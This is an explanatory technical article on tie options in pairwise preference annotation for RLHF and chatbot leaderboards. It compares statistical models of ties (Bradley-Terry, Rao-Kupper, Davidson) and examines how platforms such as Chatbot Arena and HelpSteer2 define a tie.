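# Tie options in pairwise preference annotation: how a tie is defined and why it does not remove label ambiguity

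## Pairwise preference labels and the argument for a tie option

In pairwise preference annotation, a person, called the annotator, compares two items and picks the better one. AI developers use it mostly on the outputs of language models. Some use the labels to rank finished models, as the public leaderboard Chatbot Arena does with its visitors' votes. Others use them to train models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model to answer users' questions. They then collect preference labels and train a second model, the reward model, to predict them. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its answers earn high scores from the reward model.

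In many annotation tasks, known as forced-choice tasks, the annotator must pick a winner for every pair. Others add a tie option, a third choice such as "equal" or "no preference". Many pairs contain two answers that are about equally good, and an annotator who can report that has no reason to make up a preference. Whether a tie option also removes the ambiguity from the labels depends partly on what happens to them after annotation.

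### From the screen to the reward model

In one conversation in HH-RLHF, a dataset that the AI company Anthropic collected to train a helpful and harmless assistant, a user wants help setting up an outdoor running routine. The annotator had to choose between "What kind of running are you interested in?" and "Sure, what kind of program are you looking for?" The dataset records the first reply as chosen and the second as rejected. Liu, Ge and Zhu (2024), in *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties*, reprint the pair as an example of two replies with almost no difference between them. Anthropic's annotators marked their choices on an eight-point scale. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, a chapter of the same book, notes that a scale with an even number of points does not allow a tie, and that Anthropic reduced the eight points to a binary label before training anyway.

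A reward model takes a prompt and one reply as input and outputs a single number, the score. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small layer that produces the number. To learn from comparisons it needs a rule that links scores to choices, and the standard rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then

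P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

Only the difference a − b matters, so adding ten to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' labels as probable as possible, usually by minimizing the average of −log P(chosen beats rejected) over the dataset.

Liu and colleagues use results from another team, which trained ten separate reward models on HH-RLHF. For the running pair, the average gap between the two scores was 0.0027, which under the formula gives a 50.07% chance that the chosen reply is preferred. Across the dataset, 83.6% of pairs had average gaps between −0.6 and 2.94, where 2.94 corresponds to a 95% chance.

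The scores can represent two replies as equal, but a single binary label can't. In the Bradley-Terry model, the probability that A wins and the probability that B wins add up to 1, which leaves nothing for a third outcome. Two equal replies each have a 50% chance of winning, so equality shows up only over many labels, with about half the annotators picking each reply. A single annotator labeling the pair in the running example has to pick one, and in the binary data that pick looks the same as a label on a pair where one reply is plainly worse. If the reward model gave the two replies exactly equal scores before training on this label, the label would push the scores apart, and the gradient on the score difference would be half its maximum size.

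A developer who does offer a tie option has to decide what a tie should count for. An old and simple answer is the half-vote. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained simulated robots and Atari-playing agents from human comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long, and they let people answer that two clips were equally good. An ordinary label set the target probability of the preferred clip at 1. An "equally good" label set the target at 0.5 for each clip, so that the loss for the pair became

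−½ log P(A beats B) − ½ log P(B beats A)

This is smallest when a = b, so a tie pulls the two scores together. Christiano and colleagues also let people answer that they were unable to compare the clips, and left those pairs out of the data. On a leaderboard, a tie gives each side half a win.

The other common treatment is to drop ties. Suppose 100 people compare the outputs of two models, and 50 prefer the first, 20 prefer the second and 30 answer "tie". If the ties are dropped, the first model wins 50 of 70 comparisons, or 71%. If each tie counts as half a vote for each model, it wins 65%. Lee (2026) drops ties in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, arguing that a tie carries no information about which model is better. Lee also finds that other ways of counting ties shrink the measured margin and so raise the number of judgments needed to detect it.

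### Four sources of label ambiguity

Label ambiguity is uncertainty about which label a pair should get. At least four different situations produce it.

The difference between two replies may be small. In another HH-RLHF pair, a user wants to buy a men's suit and doesn't know how to start. One reply asks about the price range and the other asks about the user's measurements. The average reward gap between the two replies across the ten reward models is 0.00019.

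An annotator may also answer differently on another day. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) measured this directly. Participants compared pairs of answers to their own ChatGPT queries, one generated with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten of them judged the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 comparisons (68%). In the other 24, they chose the other answer or "about the same". They repeated 17 of 29 slight preferences and 34 of 46 strong ones. Scores for single replies also vary. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that an annotator scored a neutral reply to the question of whether Kanye is a good role model twice, giving it 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

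Annotators can also disagree because the task is unclear. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined why annotators disagreed on some pairs. One prompt was "Pretend you are a postgresql server" (PostgreSQL is a database program). One reply is a speech in character about being a robust and scalable server. The other prints the program's command prompt and asks what to do now. Both replies reflect sensible readings of the request, and which is better depends on the reading the annotator has in mind.

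Finally, people may want different things even when the task is clear and each annotator is consistent. In an example from the same study, a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One reply has 356 words and includes a numbered list of factors to consider, while the other has 53 words. Zhang and colleagues classify this disagreement under verbosity, because people differ in how much detail they like. Annotators can disagree in this way even when each is sure of their own answer.

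*Beyond Consensus* (2026) proposes a general taxonomy of annotator disagreement in language tasks that makes similar distinctions. It sorts the causes into features of the data, the task and the annotators, and separates random from systematic variation. An annotator's day-to-day inconsistency is largely random, whereas a preference for short answers is systematic, so the same people should split in the same way if they see the pair again. The causes also interact, since an unclear task can make annotators inconsistent. Because they can all produce the same binary label, identifying the cause requires a repeat session with the same annotator, a second annotator, or a better description of the task.

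### Kappa

People who collect labels usually judge their quality by how far annotators agree. The raw percentage flatters them, because two annotators who toss coins will agree on half of all pairs. Kappa is a family of measures that correct for this. Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2025), in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*, give the general form:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

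A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means less agreement than expected by chance.

Suppose two annotators label the same 100 pairs under forced choice. On 80 pairs one answer is visibly better, half the time the left one and half the time the right one, and both annotators pick it. On the other 20 neither annotator sees any difference, and each of them guesses. On average the guesses coincide on ten pairs and clash on ten:

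| | Annotator 2 picks left | Annotator 2 picks right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 picks left | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Annotator 1 picks right | 5 | 45 | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

They agree on 90 pairs. Each picks "left" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.8. Vanbelle and colleagues find kappa easier to interpret in terms of disagreement. These annotators disagree on 10% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance, so they disagree one fifth as often as chance would predict.

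Chance agreement depends on how often each person uses each label. In a medical example from Vanbelle and colleagues, two obstetricians classify 20 fetal heart-rate traces as normal or abnormal and agree on 17 (85%). One calls 30% of the traces abnormal and the other 45%. If both assigned labels at random in those proportions, they would be expected to agree 52% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the best-known version of kappa, uses this figure for chance agreement and comes to 0.69. The same formula can measure one person's consistency when they judge everything twice.

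Real preference data fall well short of either example. Zhang and colleagues report a kappa of 0.268 for MultiPref, a dataset with four annotators per pair, and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, which has three to five. (Both figures come from a weighted version, which penalizes large disagreements on a graded scale more than small ones.)

### The argument for a tie option

If some of that disagreement is guesswork, a better answer form ought to help. The argument has five premises:

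1. Some pairs show an annotator no difference worth a preference.
2. Forced to choose on such a pair, the annotator guesses at random.
3. Given a tie option, annotators use it on those pairs and only those.
4. A tie means the same thing whoever gives it.
5. Label ambiguity comes from such pairs.

Therefore a tie option removes label ambiguity.

People do answer "tie" when they can. *TODO* (2024), a paper on training with three-way labels, reports that ties make up 29.4% of a public dataset of Chatbot Arena conversations. The participants who compared answers with and without personal details had a middle option, and 148 of the 821 judgments that passed quality checks were ties. In UltraFeedback, a dataset in which the language model GPT-4 scored the answers, 17.0% of pairs have identical scores.

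Liu and colleagues formally assume that people guess when they see no difference, so a forced label on a pair they would call a tie is equally likely to go to either reply. In the earlier example of 100 people, 50 prefer the first model, 20 prefer the second and 30 are undecided, so the first model leads by five to two among those with a preference. If the 30 are forced to choose, on average 15 go each way, and the lead falls to 65 to 35, which is less than two to one. Counting each tie as half a vote for each model gives the same 65%, but forced choices add random variation. Liu and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If people's real answers follow a model with a tie outcome, and forced answers on ties are random, then a Bradley-Terry model fitted to the forced labels understates the gap between replies.

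The idea that annotators reserve ties for close pairs has a psychological rationale that goes back to the statisticians Rao and Kupper in 1967. In their account, a judge who can't sense a small difference declares a tie. The idea also has some support in the comparisons Lee analyzes, where ties concentrate when the margin between two models is small.

It is mostly a working assumption that all ties mean the same thing. The assumption is convenient because every tie can then be counted as 0.5, whichever annotator it comes from. A careful form can make it more plausible by giving other reasons for not choosing their own button, as Christiano and colleagues did for people who were unable to compare two clips.

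The ambiguity seems to come from close pairs, since slight preferences were less likely than strong ones to persist in the three-day repeat session. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, likewise expect human judges to be less consistent and less confident in choosing a winner when two outputs are very similar in quality.

If the premises hold, both annotators answer "tie" on the 20 pairs where they had guessed. This removes the ten disagreements in the table above and raises kappa from 0.8 to 1.

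Another argument for a tie option is that leaving it out wastes information. Rao and Kupper objected that a model without ties ignores some of the information in "no preference" answers, and Chen and colleagues quote them in criticizing current practice. The developers of Meta's Llama 3 models, for example, discarded pairs with similar responses before training on preferences. Chen and colleagues object that such judgments are expensive to collect and potentially useful. In the running example, a single "equal" label would have given roughly the same result as the estimates of ten trained reward models, which put the gap between the responses at about zero. Christiano and colleagues made a related observation in 2017 about Atari experiments in which a program stood in for the human and recorded a tie whenever neither clip had earned any points. They wrote that these ties still gave the reward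 model significant information, as long as they were not too common.

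## The tie as a threshold in statistical models of comparison

In those Atari experiments, the program could read how many points each clip had earned. A person comparing two written replies has only an impression of how good each one is, and that impression may change on a second reading. Since about 1960, statisticians have modeled ties by assuming that a judge answers "tie" whenever the perceived difference is below some threshold. The threshold depends on the judge, so two people with identical impressions of a pair can label it differently.

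### A noisy difference and a band around zero

Suppose reply A has true score a and reply B has true score b. Each time an annotator compares them, they perceive a difference

X = (a − b) + noise

where the noise averages zero and changes from one occasion to the next. Under forced choice, the annotator picks A if X is positive and B if X is negative. If the noise follows a normal distribution, this is the Thurstone-Mosteller model, which grew out of work by the psychologist L. L. Thurstone in the 1920s. If it follows the logistic distribution, a bell curve with somewhat heavier tails, this is the Bradley-Terry model.

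X is practically never exactly zero, so neither model leaves room for a tie. *Some aspects of paired-comparison experiments* (1959), a dissertation from Virginia Polytechnic Institute, points out that this amounts to assuming that judges can perceive every difference, however small. The dissertation puts a band around zero instead, and a judge whose X falls inside the band declares a tie. The statisticians Glenn and David published this model in 1960. Weng (1960), in *A Comparison of Two Scaling Procedures in Paired-Comparison Experiments Involving Ties*, writes it out for a band that runs from −τ to τ:

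P(A wins) = Φ(a − b − τ)

P(B wins) = Φ(b − a − τ)

P(tie) = 1 − P(A wins) − P(B wins)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and τ is the neutrality threshold. The judge answers "tie" when the size of the perceived difference is below τ.

Weng also checked the model against data from 16 experiments with a no-preference answer. In 12 of them, observers compared colors, and in the other four, consumers compared variations of a food product. With normally distributed noise, the mismatch between predicted and observed counts stayed under Weng's cutoff in nine of the 16. A correct model would exceed that cutoff about one time in ten, so seven failures are too many to attribute to chance. This may be partly because the model gives every judge the same threshold and amount of noise.

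Rao and Kupper did the same for logistic noise in 1967. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, state their model with a threshold η, which can't be negative, and ν = e^η:

P(A wins) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + νeᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a + η))

P(B wins) = eᵇ / (νeᵃ + eᵇ) = 1 / (1 + e^(a − b + η))

P(tie) = (ν² − 1)eᵃeᵇ / ((eᵃ + νeᵇ)(νeᵃ + eᵇ))

A threshold of zero makes ν equal to 1 and reduces the model to the Bradley-Terry model. For two replies with the same score, the tie probability is (ν − 1)/(ν + 1), which is 10% for a threshold of 0.2. Chen and colleagues, who used the model to train language models on ties, assumed that equally good outputs tie half the time, so they set ν to 3, a threshold of about 1.1.

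An annotator with that threshold names a winner on half of all equal pairs, because noise moves X outside the band. They also answer "tie" on 25% of pairs with a score difference of 2. In a threshold model, annotators reserve ties for pairs in which they perceive no clear difference on that occasion, even though the replies may differ in quality. A single "tie" label is therefore only moderate evidence that two replies are equally good.

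Agresti (1992), in *Analysis of Ordinal Paired Comparison Data*, treats both models as cases of one construction. Cutpoints divide the possible values of X into intervals, and the annotator's answer depends on which interval X falls in. A single cutpoint at zero gives forced choice. Two cutpoints at equal distances on either side of zero add a tie option, and further cutpoints separate mild from strong preferences.

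Agresti's example uses a dataset that Glenn and David, Rao and Kupper, and Davidson had already used. Thirty secretaries compared five brands of typewriter ribbon in pairs, on a seven-point scale with "no preference" in the middle, and 43 of the 300 answers were "no preference". Agresti's logistic fit has a threshold of 0.37. It predicts 2.5 ties among the 30 secretaries for the two brands furthest apart, whose scores differ by 1.94, and 5.5 for the two closest brands. The observed counts were three and four. The fit is good overall, but counts this small could hardly show that close brands tie more often.

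### Davidson's model

The model that Davidson published in 1970 has no band. It starts from the choice axiom, a rule that the mathematical psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed in 1959. For pairs, the axiom requires the ratio of A's wins to B's wins to equal eᵃ/eᵇ, whether or not a tie is on offer. The Rao-Kupper model breaks this rule, as Chen and colleagues note. Davidson kept it and added one requirement, that the probability of a tie be proportional to the geometric mean of the two win probabilities (the square root of their product). With D = eᵃ + eᵇ + δe^((a + b)/2), the model is

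P(A wins) = eᵃ / D

P(B wins) = eᵇ / D

P(tie) = δe^((a + b)/2) / D

Close pairs still tie more often than distant ones, but no part of the formulas represents a limit of perception. *Davidson-Luce model for multi-item choice with ties* (2019) describes δ simply as the prevalence of ties, which will differ between applications. Two equal replies tie with probability δ/(2 + δ).

Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, show that Davidson's model is equivalent to two decisions in a row. The first is a gate, which determines whether the annotator names a winner at all. Writing Δ for a − b,

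P(annotator names a winner) = (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2)) / (e^(Δ/2) + e^(−Δ/2) + δ)

This depends on the size of the difference and not on its direction. If the annotator does name a winner, the choice then follows the ordinary Bradley-Terry formula. The Rao-Kupper model can't be split up in this way. Arnaudo and colleagues describe it as an ordered logit, in which one perceived number and two cutpoints settle both whether there is a winner and which reply it is. (In Agresti's terms, the Rao-Kupper model is the three-answer case of a cumulative model. *A General Pairwise Comparison Model for Extremely Sparse Networks* (2020) identifies Davidson's as the three-answer case of Agresti's other family, which applies the logistic formula to neighboring answers, such as "win" against "tie".)

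Dropping ties from a dataset has different effects under the two models. Under Davidson's model, the remaining labels follow a Bradley-Terry model with the original scores, so dropping ties loses some data but introduces no bias. Under the Rao-Kupper model, annotators name a winner only when their impression is fairly strong, so their picks are right more often than forced choices. If A's score is 0.5 higher than B's, A wins 62% of forced choices, but an annotator with a threshold of 1.1 picks A in 68% of the comparisons where they name a winner. Dropping that annotator's ties therefore exaggerates A's lead.

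In the earlier example with 50 votes for the first model, 20 for the second and 30 ties, counting each tie as half a vote for each model gave the first model 65%, the same share it would get in a forced choice if undecided people guessed at random. Davidson's model predicts that a forced choice would give 71%, the same as dropping the ties. The Rao-Kupper model fits the votes exactly when the score difference and the threshold are both 0.69, and it predicts 67%. Choosing between dropping and splitting ties therefore also means choosing between assumptions about what undecided people would do if they had to pick a model. A developer could test these assumptions by showing the same pairs with and without a tie option.

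The models also make different predictions for pairs that are far apart. Suppose both are set so that equal replies tie half the time. The table shows the share of ties each model predicts when annotators who name a winner favor A by a given ratio.

| Votes for A to votes for B | Ties, Rao-Kupper | Ties, Davidson |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 10 to 1 | 31% | 37% |
| 100 to 1 | 7% | 17% |
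| 1,000 to 1 | 0.8% | 6% |

The two models would be hard to tell apart on close pairs. On a pair where hardly anyone prefers B, a model with a band around zero predicts few ties, whereas Davidson's model still predicts a noticeable number.

Davidson's model partly supports counting a tie as half a vote for each item. According to *Ranking in the generalized Bradley-Terry models when the strong connection condition fails* (2014), if every pair of items is compared the same number of times, the model ranks the items in the same order as a points system that awards two points for a win and one for a tie. However, when equal items tie half the time (δ = 2), the share of A's wins plus half the ties is e^(a/2) / (e^(a/2) + e^(b/2)), so a Bradley-Terry model that counts ties as half-votes estimates every score difference at exactly half its true size.

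### Two annotators with different thresholds

Take two annotators who follow the Rao-Kupper model and have the same view of quality. In every pair they label, the better reply leads by 0.5. One annotator has a threshold of 0.2 and the other a threshold of 1.1.

| Threshold | Picks the better reply | Picks the worse reply | Answers "tie" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 57.4% | 33.2% | 9.4% |
| 1.1 | 35.4% | 16.8% | 47.8% |

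The second annotator chooses "tie" about five times as often as the first. Their labels match with probability 0.574 × 0.354 + 0.332 × 0.168 + 0.094 × 0.478, or 30.4%. If the replies in each pair appear in random order, each annotator picks the left reply as often as the right one, and chance agreement is 2 × 0.453 × 0.261 + 0.094 × 0.478, or 28.1%. Kappa is therefore about 0.03.

Under forced choice, each annotator chooses by the sign of X and picks the better reply 62.2% of the time. The two annotators agree on 53.0% of pairs, against 50% by chance, so kappa is about 0.06. Kappa is very low with or without the tie option because a difference of 0.5 is small compared with the noise, but the tie option still cuts agreement beyond chance by about half.

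This calculation assumes that annotators follow even a faint impression when they have to choose, whereas Liu and colleagues assume that they guess. If both annotators guess at random whenever X falls inside their band, forced choice gives a kappa of about 0.045, still above 0.03. In the model, faint impressions carry some information, because X favors the better reply 56% of the time when the second annotator answers "tie". A forced choice could capture that information.

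Different thresholds aren't the main cause of the drop in this example, since kappa would also be about 0.03 if both annotators had a threshold of 1.1. Every pair has the same score difference, so only the noise determines which pairs get a tie, and the two annotators' ties coincide no more often than chance. A dataset that mixes equal pairs with clearly different ones behaves differently:

| Score differences | Thresholds | Kappa, forced choice | Kappa, tie option |
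|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.2 and 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| All 0.5 | 1.1 and 1.1 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Half 0, half 8 | 3 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.85 |
| Half 0, half 8 | 0.2 and 3 | 0.50 | 0.39 |

The third row resembles the case assumed in the argument for a tie option. The pairs are either equal or far apart, both annotators have a threshold well above the noise, and the tie option raises kappa a great deal. In the last row, one annotator has a much lower threshold and names a winner on nearly every equal pair, while the other calls most of them ties. Kappa is then lower than it would be without the option. So even if all the ambiguity in a dataset comes from close pairs, a tie option can reduce agreement when annotators have different thresholds.

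### Threshold and noise

A threshold of 1.1 means little without its unit. If the scores, the threshold and the noise all double, every probability in the model stays the same, so the labels can't determine their absolute sizes. Statisticians deal with this by fixing the noise. Weng sets its variance to 1, and the Rao-Kupper formulas imply a standard deviation of about 1.8. When Agresti fits the ribbon data with normal noise, the threshold is 0.22 and the largest difference between brands is 1.10. With logistic noise, they are 0.37 and 1.94. The two sets of numbers describe the same answers in different units. An annotator's labels can identify only the sizes of the threshold and the score differences relative to the noise.

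This makes tie rates hard to interpret. Suppose an annotator has a threshold of 1 and the scale of their logistic noise rises from 0.25 to 1. Their tie rate on pairs that differ by 2 rises from 2% to 22%, because the noise more often carries X into the band. An annotator with a noise scale of only 0.25 but a wider threshold of about 1.69 would also tie on 22% of these pairs. From that tie rate alone, we couldn't tell whether an annotator has a wide band or noisy perception.

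The same increase in noise has the opposite effect on equal pairs, lowering the first annotator's tie rate from 96% to 46%, because X now often lands outside the band. An unsteady annotator therefore marks too few equal pairs as ties and too many unequal ones.

Asking the same annotator again doesn't separate the threshold from the noise, because the chance that they repeat an answer depends on the same ratios. A second annotator can help if both label the same pairs and the true scores are the same for both. If one picks the better reply less reliably across those pairs, that annotator is noisier than the other, and the analyst can then compare their thresholds as well. This doesn't work when one prefers long answers and the other short ones, because they then have no shared scores on which to base the comparison.

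### Ties that are not transitive

Economists usually assume that indifference is transitive, meaning that a person who is indifferent between x and y, and between y and z, is also indifferent between x and z. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, rejected the assumption because people can't discriminate perfectly between options. Luce's example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. An experimenter prepares 401 cups. The first contains one cube's weight of sugar, and each later cup contains a hundredth of a cube more than the one before, so the last contains five. The person can't taste the difference between any two neighboring cups, so they would call all 400 neighboring pairs ties, even though they prefer the first cup to the last.

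Luce called this structure a semiorder. In its simplest form, a person prefers x to y exactly when x's value exceeds y's by more than a fixed threshold. Preferences are transitive because two differences above the threshold add up to a larger one, but ties are not, because two differences below the threshold can add up to one above it. The Rao-Kupper model is roughly a semiorder with noise, while Davidson's model follows the choice axiom that Luce proposed three years after the semiorder.

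Counting a tie as half a vote for each response treats the two as equal, and equality is transitive. Suppose an annotator calls A and B a tie, calls B and C a tie, and prefers A to C. The ties pull all three scores together, while the preference pushes A and C apart. If the labels count equally, the best Bradley-Terry fit puts A 0.76 above B and B 0.76 above C. This gives A a 68% chance of beating B, although the annotator called them a tie. A model with a threshold can fit all three answers. Scores of 1.6, 0.8 and 0 with a threshold of 1 reproduce them exactly, without noise. How often annotators give such answers would have to be measured.

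### Half-votes when thresholds vary

Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, simulated experiments in which observers could choose a tie and the analyst counted each tie as half a vote. The guide deals mainly with image quality and measures differences in a unit where a gap of 1 means that 75% of observers pick the better image. The simulated observers answered "no preference" when the difference was below a threshold that varied randomly around 0.7, with a spread of 0.3. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk ran 10,000 experiments with this option and compared them with the same experiments under forced choice.

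The tie option narrowed the confidence intervals, but it also made the estimated differences too small in every case, and this bias was large enough to cancel the gain. An analyst who looked only at interval width would wrongly conclude that the tie option had improved the experiment. Both effects are easy to reproduce for one pair with a true gap of 1 and a fixed threshold of 0.7. About 29% of observers answer "no preference". If each tie counts as half a vote for each image, the better image's share falls from 75% to 73%, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.9. The variance of a single vote falls by a third, because a tie always counts as 0.5 instead of 0 or 1.

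Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk recommend forced choice without ties. Their result is stronger evidence against counting ties as half-votes than against offering the option, since they also write that a model of the "no preference" answer could remove the bias. They say that fitting such a model requires extra data, namely observers' answers to pairs of identical images. Those answers show how often people name a winner when the images don't differ, which fixes the ratio of threshold to noise in a threshold model. Text annotation could easily include the same check by showing the same reply twice in a few pairs, although annotators who notice the repetition would answer "tie" more readily than they do on ordinary pairs.

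### Tie parameters that vary

Eggen and van der Linden's *The Use of Models for Paired Comparisons with Ties* reviews several models that add tie parameters to older models without ties. The Rao-Kupper and Davidson models each have a single tie parameter for the whole dataset, which can fit large datasets badly. When Ameli and colleagues applied both models to Chatbot Arena votes, the errors on ties exceeded 10%.

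They replaced the single tie parameter with one for each pair of chatbots. Estimating all of these separately would risk overfitting, so they gave each chatbot a few parameters of its own and modeled a pair's tie parameter as a sum of contributions from its two members. They chose a sum over a product because in a product one chatbot with a low contribution would suppress ties with every opponent. The new model reduced the error on ties by two orders of magnitude and also fitted wins and losses better. The extra parameters were bound to improve the fit somewhat, but a reduction this large suggests that the score difference alone predicts poorly how often two chatbots tie. The reason remains unclear because each pair is judged by different visitors asking different questions, so its tie parameter can reflect the visitors and their questions as well as the chatbots.

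Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, lets the tie probability depend on how strong the two competitors are on average. The evidence comes from 19,453 tournament chess games between players whose ratings were at most 200 points apart. For a given rating difference, draws were more common the higher the players' average rating. Neither Rao and Kupper's model nor Davidson's can represent this, because adding the same amount to both scores leaves their tie probabilities unchanged. Glickman changes the tie term in Davidson's model to

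e^(β₀ + (1 + β₁)(a + b)/2)

When β₁ = 0, this is Davidson's term with δ = e^β₀. When β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1, two players with scores of 0 draw 33% of their games, and two with scores of 2 draw 79%. The ratio of wins to losses is the same as in Davidson's model.

A draw in chess is a result on the board, so it involves no judge's threshold. Glickman suggests that strong players draw more because they make fewer mistakes and are better at neutralizing each other's plans. Ties in annotation could similarly be more common between two excellent replies than between two poor ones with the same score difference, if the excellent replies are harder to tell apart, but the chess data can't show whether this happens.

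Arnaudo and colleagues fit a separate tie parameter for each quality on which items might differ. In their study, AI judges compare two texts, such as cover letters, and name the qualities on which the texts differ. A quality that the judge doesn't mention counts as a third outcome, like a tie. The fitted tie parameters span two orders of magnitude. They note that a judge can leave out a quality because the texts are similar on it, but equally because the judge didn't find it salient. In a further test, they forecast which qualities a judge would mention when comparing student essays. Forecasts that used score differences had only 3% to 23% less squared error than forecasts that used how often the judge mentions each quality in general. An outcome that a model treats as "no difference" may therefore depend more on the judge's habits than on the items.

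Giving each annotator a separate threshold would be the most direct way to represent people who differ in when they call a tie. In the Rao-Kupper formulas, this only means replacing η with ηₖ for annotator k. Rao and Kupper's own reasoning suggests individual thresholds. Chen and colleagues quote them on judges whose "sense of perception is not sharp enough", which is a trait of a person, but the Rao-Kupper model gives all judges the same threshold.

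A shared threshold can hide differences between annotators. If the two annotators in the worked example each label half of a large set of pairs with a score difference of 0.5, their pooled answers are 46% for the better reply, 25% for the worse one and 29% ties. The standard Rao-Kupper model fits these figures perfectly with a score difference of 0.48 and a threshold of 0.62. The fitted difference is close to the actual 0.5, but the threshold describes neither annotator, and this cannot be detected from the pooled totals.

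Estimating individual thresholds requires a record of who gave each label, enough labels from each person, and pairs that several people have judged. The ribbon data used in all three original papers could not have been used to estimate them. Agresti wanted to check whether answers from the same secretary were related, but the separate ratings of the 30 secretaries were not available.

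## How annotation schemes define a tie

In the threshold models, a tie means that the annotator perceived only a small difference. Annotation forms rarely define it this way. A form may leave the tie button undefined or offer other ways to avoid naming a winner. In several datasets, annotators never choose a tie, and a program creates the ties afterwards from scores or votes.

### What the form offers

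Christiano and colleagues gave their contractors an unusually clear definition. They told them to click "tie" if both clips looked about the same, and "can't tell" if they didn't understand a clip or found it hard to evaluate. According to the instructions for a pendulum-balancing task, clips in which the pendulum has fallen over will often be ties, while a pendulum off the side of the screen will often be a "can't tell". Some tasks also had tie-breakers. For a hopping robot, contractors first compared how far its center moved to the right, and if those distances were about equal, they compared how high the center was. Without the second criterion, the same clips would have produced more ties.

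In *Llama 2* (2023), the paper on an earlier family of its models, Meta describes a form on which annotators had to pick a winner first. They then rated how much better it was, and the lowest of the four ratings was "negligibly better / unsure". This rating combines two different answers. "Negligibly better" describes the replies, but "unsure" describes the annotator, who might be facing a large difference that is hard to check, such as two contradictory answers to a tax question. Christiano and colleagues' contractors could have clicked "can't tell" on a pair like that, which would have kept it out of the data. Meta kept such pairs with a chosen and a rejected reply, and used the rating only to adjust the training loss. If the chosen reply has score c and the rejected one has score r, the loss is

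log(1 + e^(r − c + m))

where the margin m is smaller for pairs with more similar replies. Even with a margin of zero, this loss pushes c above r, whereas a half-vote would pull the two scores together.

Annotators' choices in the lowest category were nearly unpredictable. On Meta's helpfulness test data, its helpfulness reward model agreed with annotators on 80.7% of the pairs they rated "significantly better" but only 54.7% of the pairs they rated "negligibly better / unsure", where chance agreement is 50%.

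Chatbot Arena, later LMArena and now Arena, lets its visitors decide what counts as a tie. In a dataset of 140,000 conversations that LMArena (2025) released, each vote has one of four outcomes: a win for either model, "tie" or "both bad". In an introduction to the site, LMArena told visitors that they might find two responses to be a tie, or find both below their standards, and added, "You decide." Visitors who were unsure which answer was better did not have to vote, so some pairs that Christiano and colleagues would have recorded as "can't tell" have no vote. Arena's current instructions, *How to Compare AI Models in Battle Mode*, dated November 20, 2026, ask visitors to vote for the response they prefer and do not define a tie.

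On Arena, a vote also determines which previous reply each of the next two models receives as context. After a win, both receive the winning reply. After a "tie" or "both bad", each receives the reply from its own side. A visitor who wants to follow up on one of the replies therefore has a small reason to vote for it, even if the two seem equally good.

According to Arena's *FAQ*, the votes feed a Bradley-Terry rating, so anyone computing the rating has to convert "tie" and "both bad" votes into numbers or drop them. Older rating code in ehalit's forum thread *Human level representation?* counts both "tie" and "tie (bothbad)" as 0.5. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database version of the 2025 votes, counts a tie as 0.5 but "both bad" as 0, the same as a loss. A model with 40 wins, 30 losses, 15 ties and 15 "both bad" votes would average above one half under the older code (0.55) but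 below it under the Stanford coding (0.475).

Other platforms offer different sets of answers. NVIDIA, in comparisons of models that answer questions about driving clips, puts "tie" in the middle of five options and lets annotators mark both outputs as bad or skip the comparison. TTS Arena, where people compare synthetic voices, has the voting rule "One choice, no skips". Judge Arena, which compares AI judges, has a tie option but no "both bad". Users objected in a forum thread titled *Add "both bad" option*. One complained that they couldn't penalize two judges that both gave a high score to a poor answer. Atla, the company that runs the platform, replied that a vote for A, a vote for B and a tie already cover every case, and that adding "both bad" would invite "both good" and "both mediocre".

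Atla's argument works if the form asks only which judge is better and the voter can tell. "Both bad" adds a judgment about absolute quality, which a comparison doesn't otherwise record. Without that option, a voter who dislikes both outputs equally has to answer "tie" or not vote, so the tie rate will probably be higher than on a form with it.

### Forced choices that average to zero

Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets are the largest recent releases of human preference data for models, and their creators have published the forms and filtering rules they used. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators choose one of seven options. Six rate one response as slightly better, better or much better than the other, and the seventh is "Neither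 response is valid". They left out "equally good" to reduce "sitting-on-the-fence behavior" and make annotators look harder for small differences.

Under their guidelines, an annotator who looks harder and still finds no other difference rates the shorter reply slightly better. If the lengths are also equal, annotators use their own judgment. The seventh option is for serious failures. In the guidelines' example, a user asks what time it is in Singapore when it is 1pm in San Francisco. One reply says 8pm and the other 10pm, but the correct answer is early the next morning. If a form had a tie option but no option for invalid replies, many annotators would presumably call this pair a tie.

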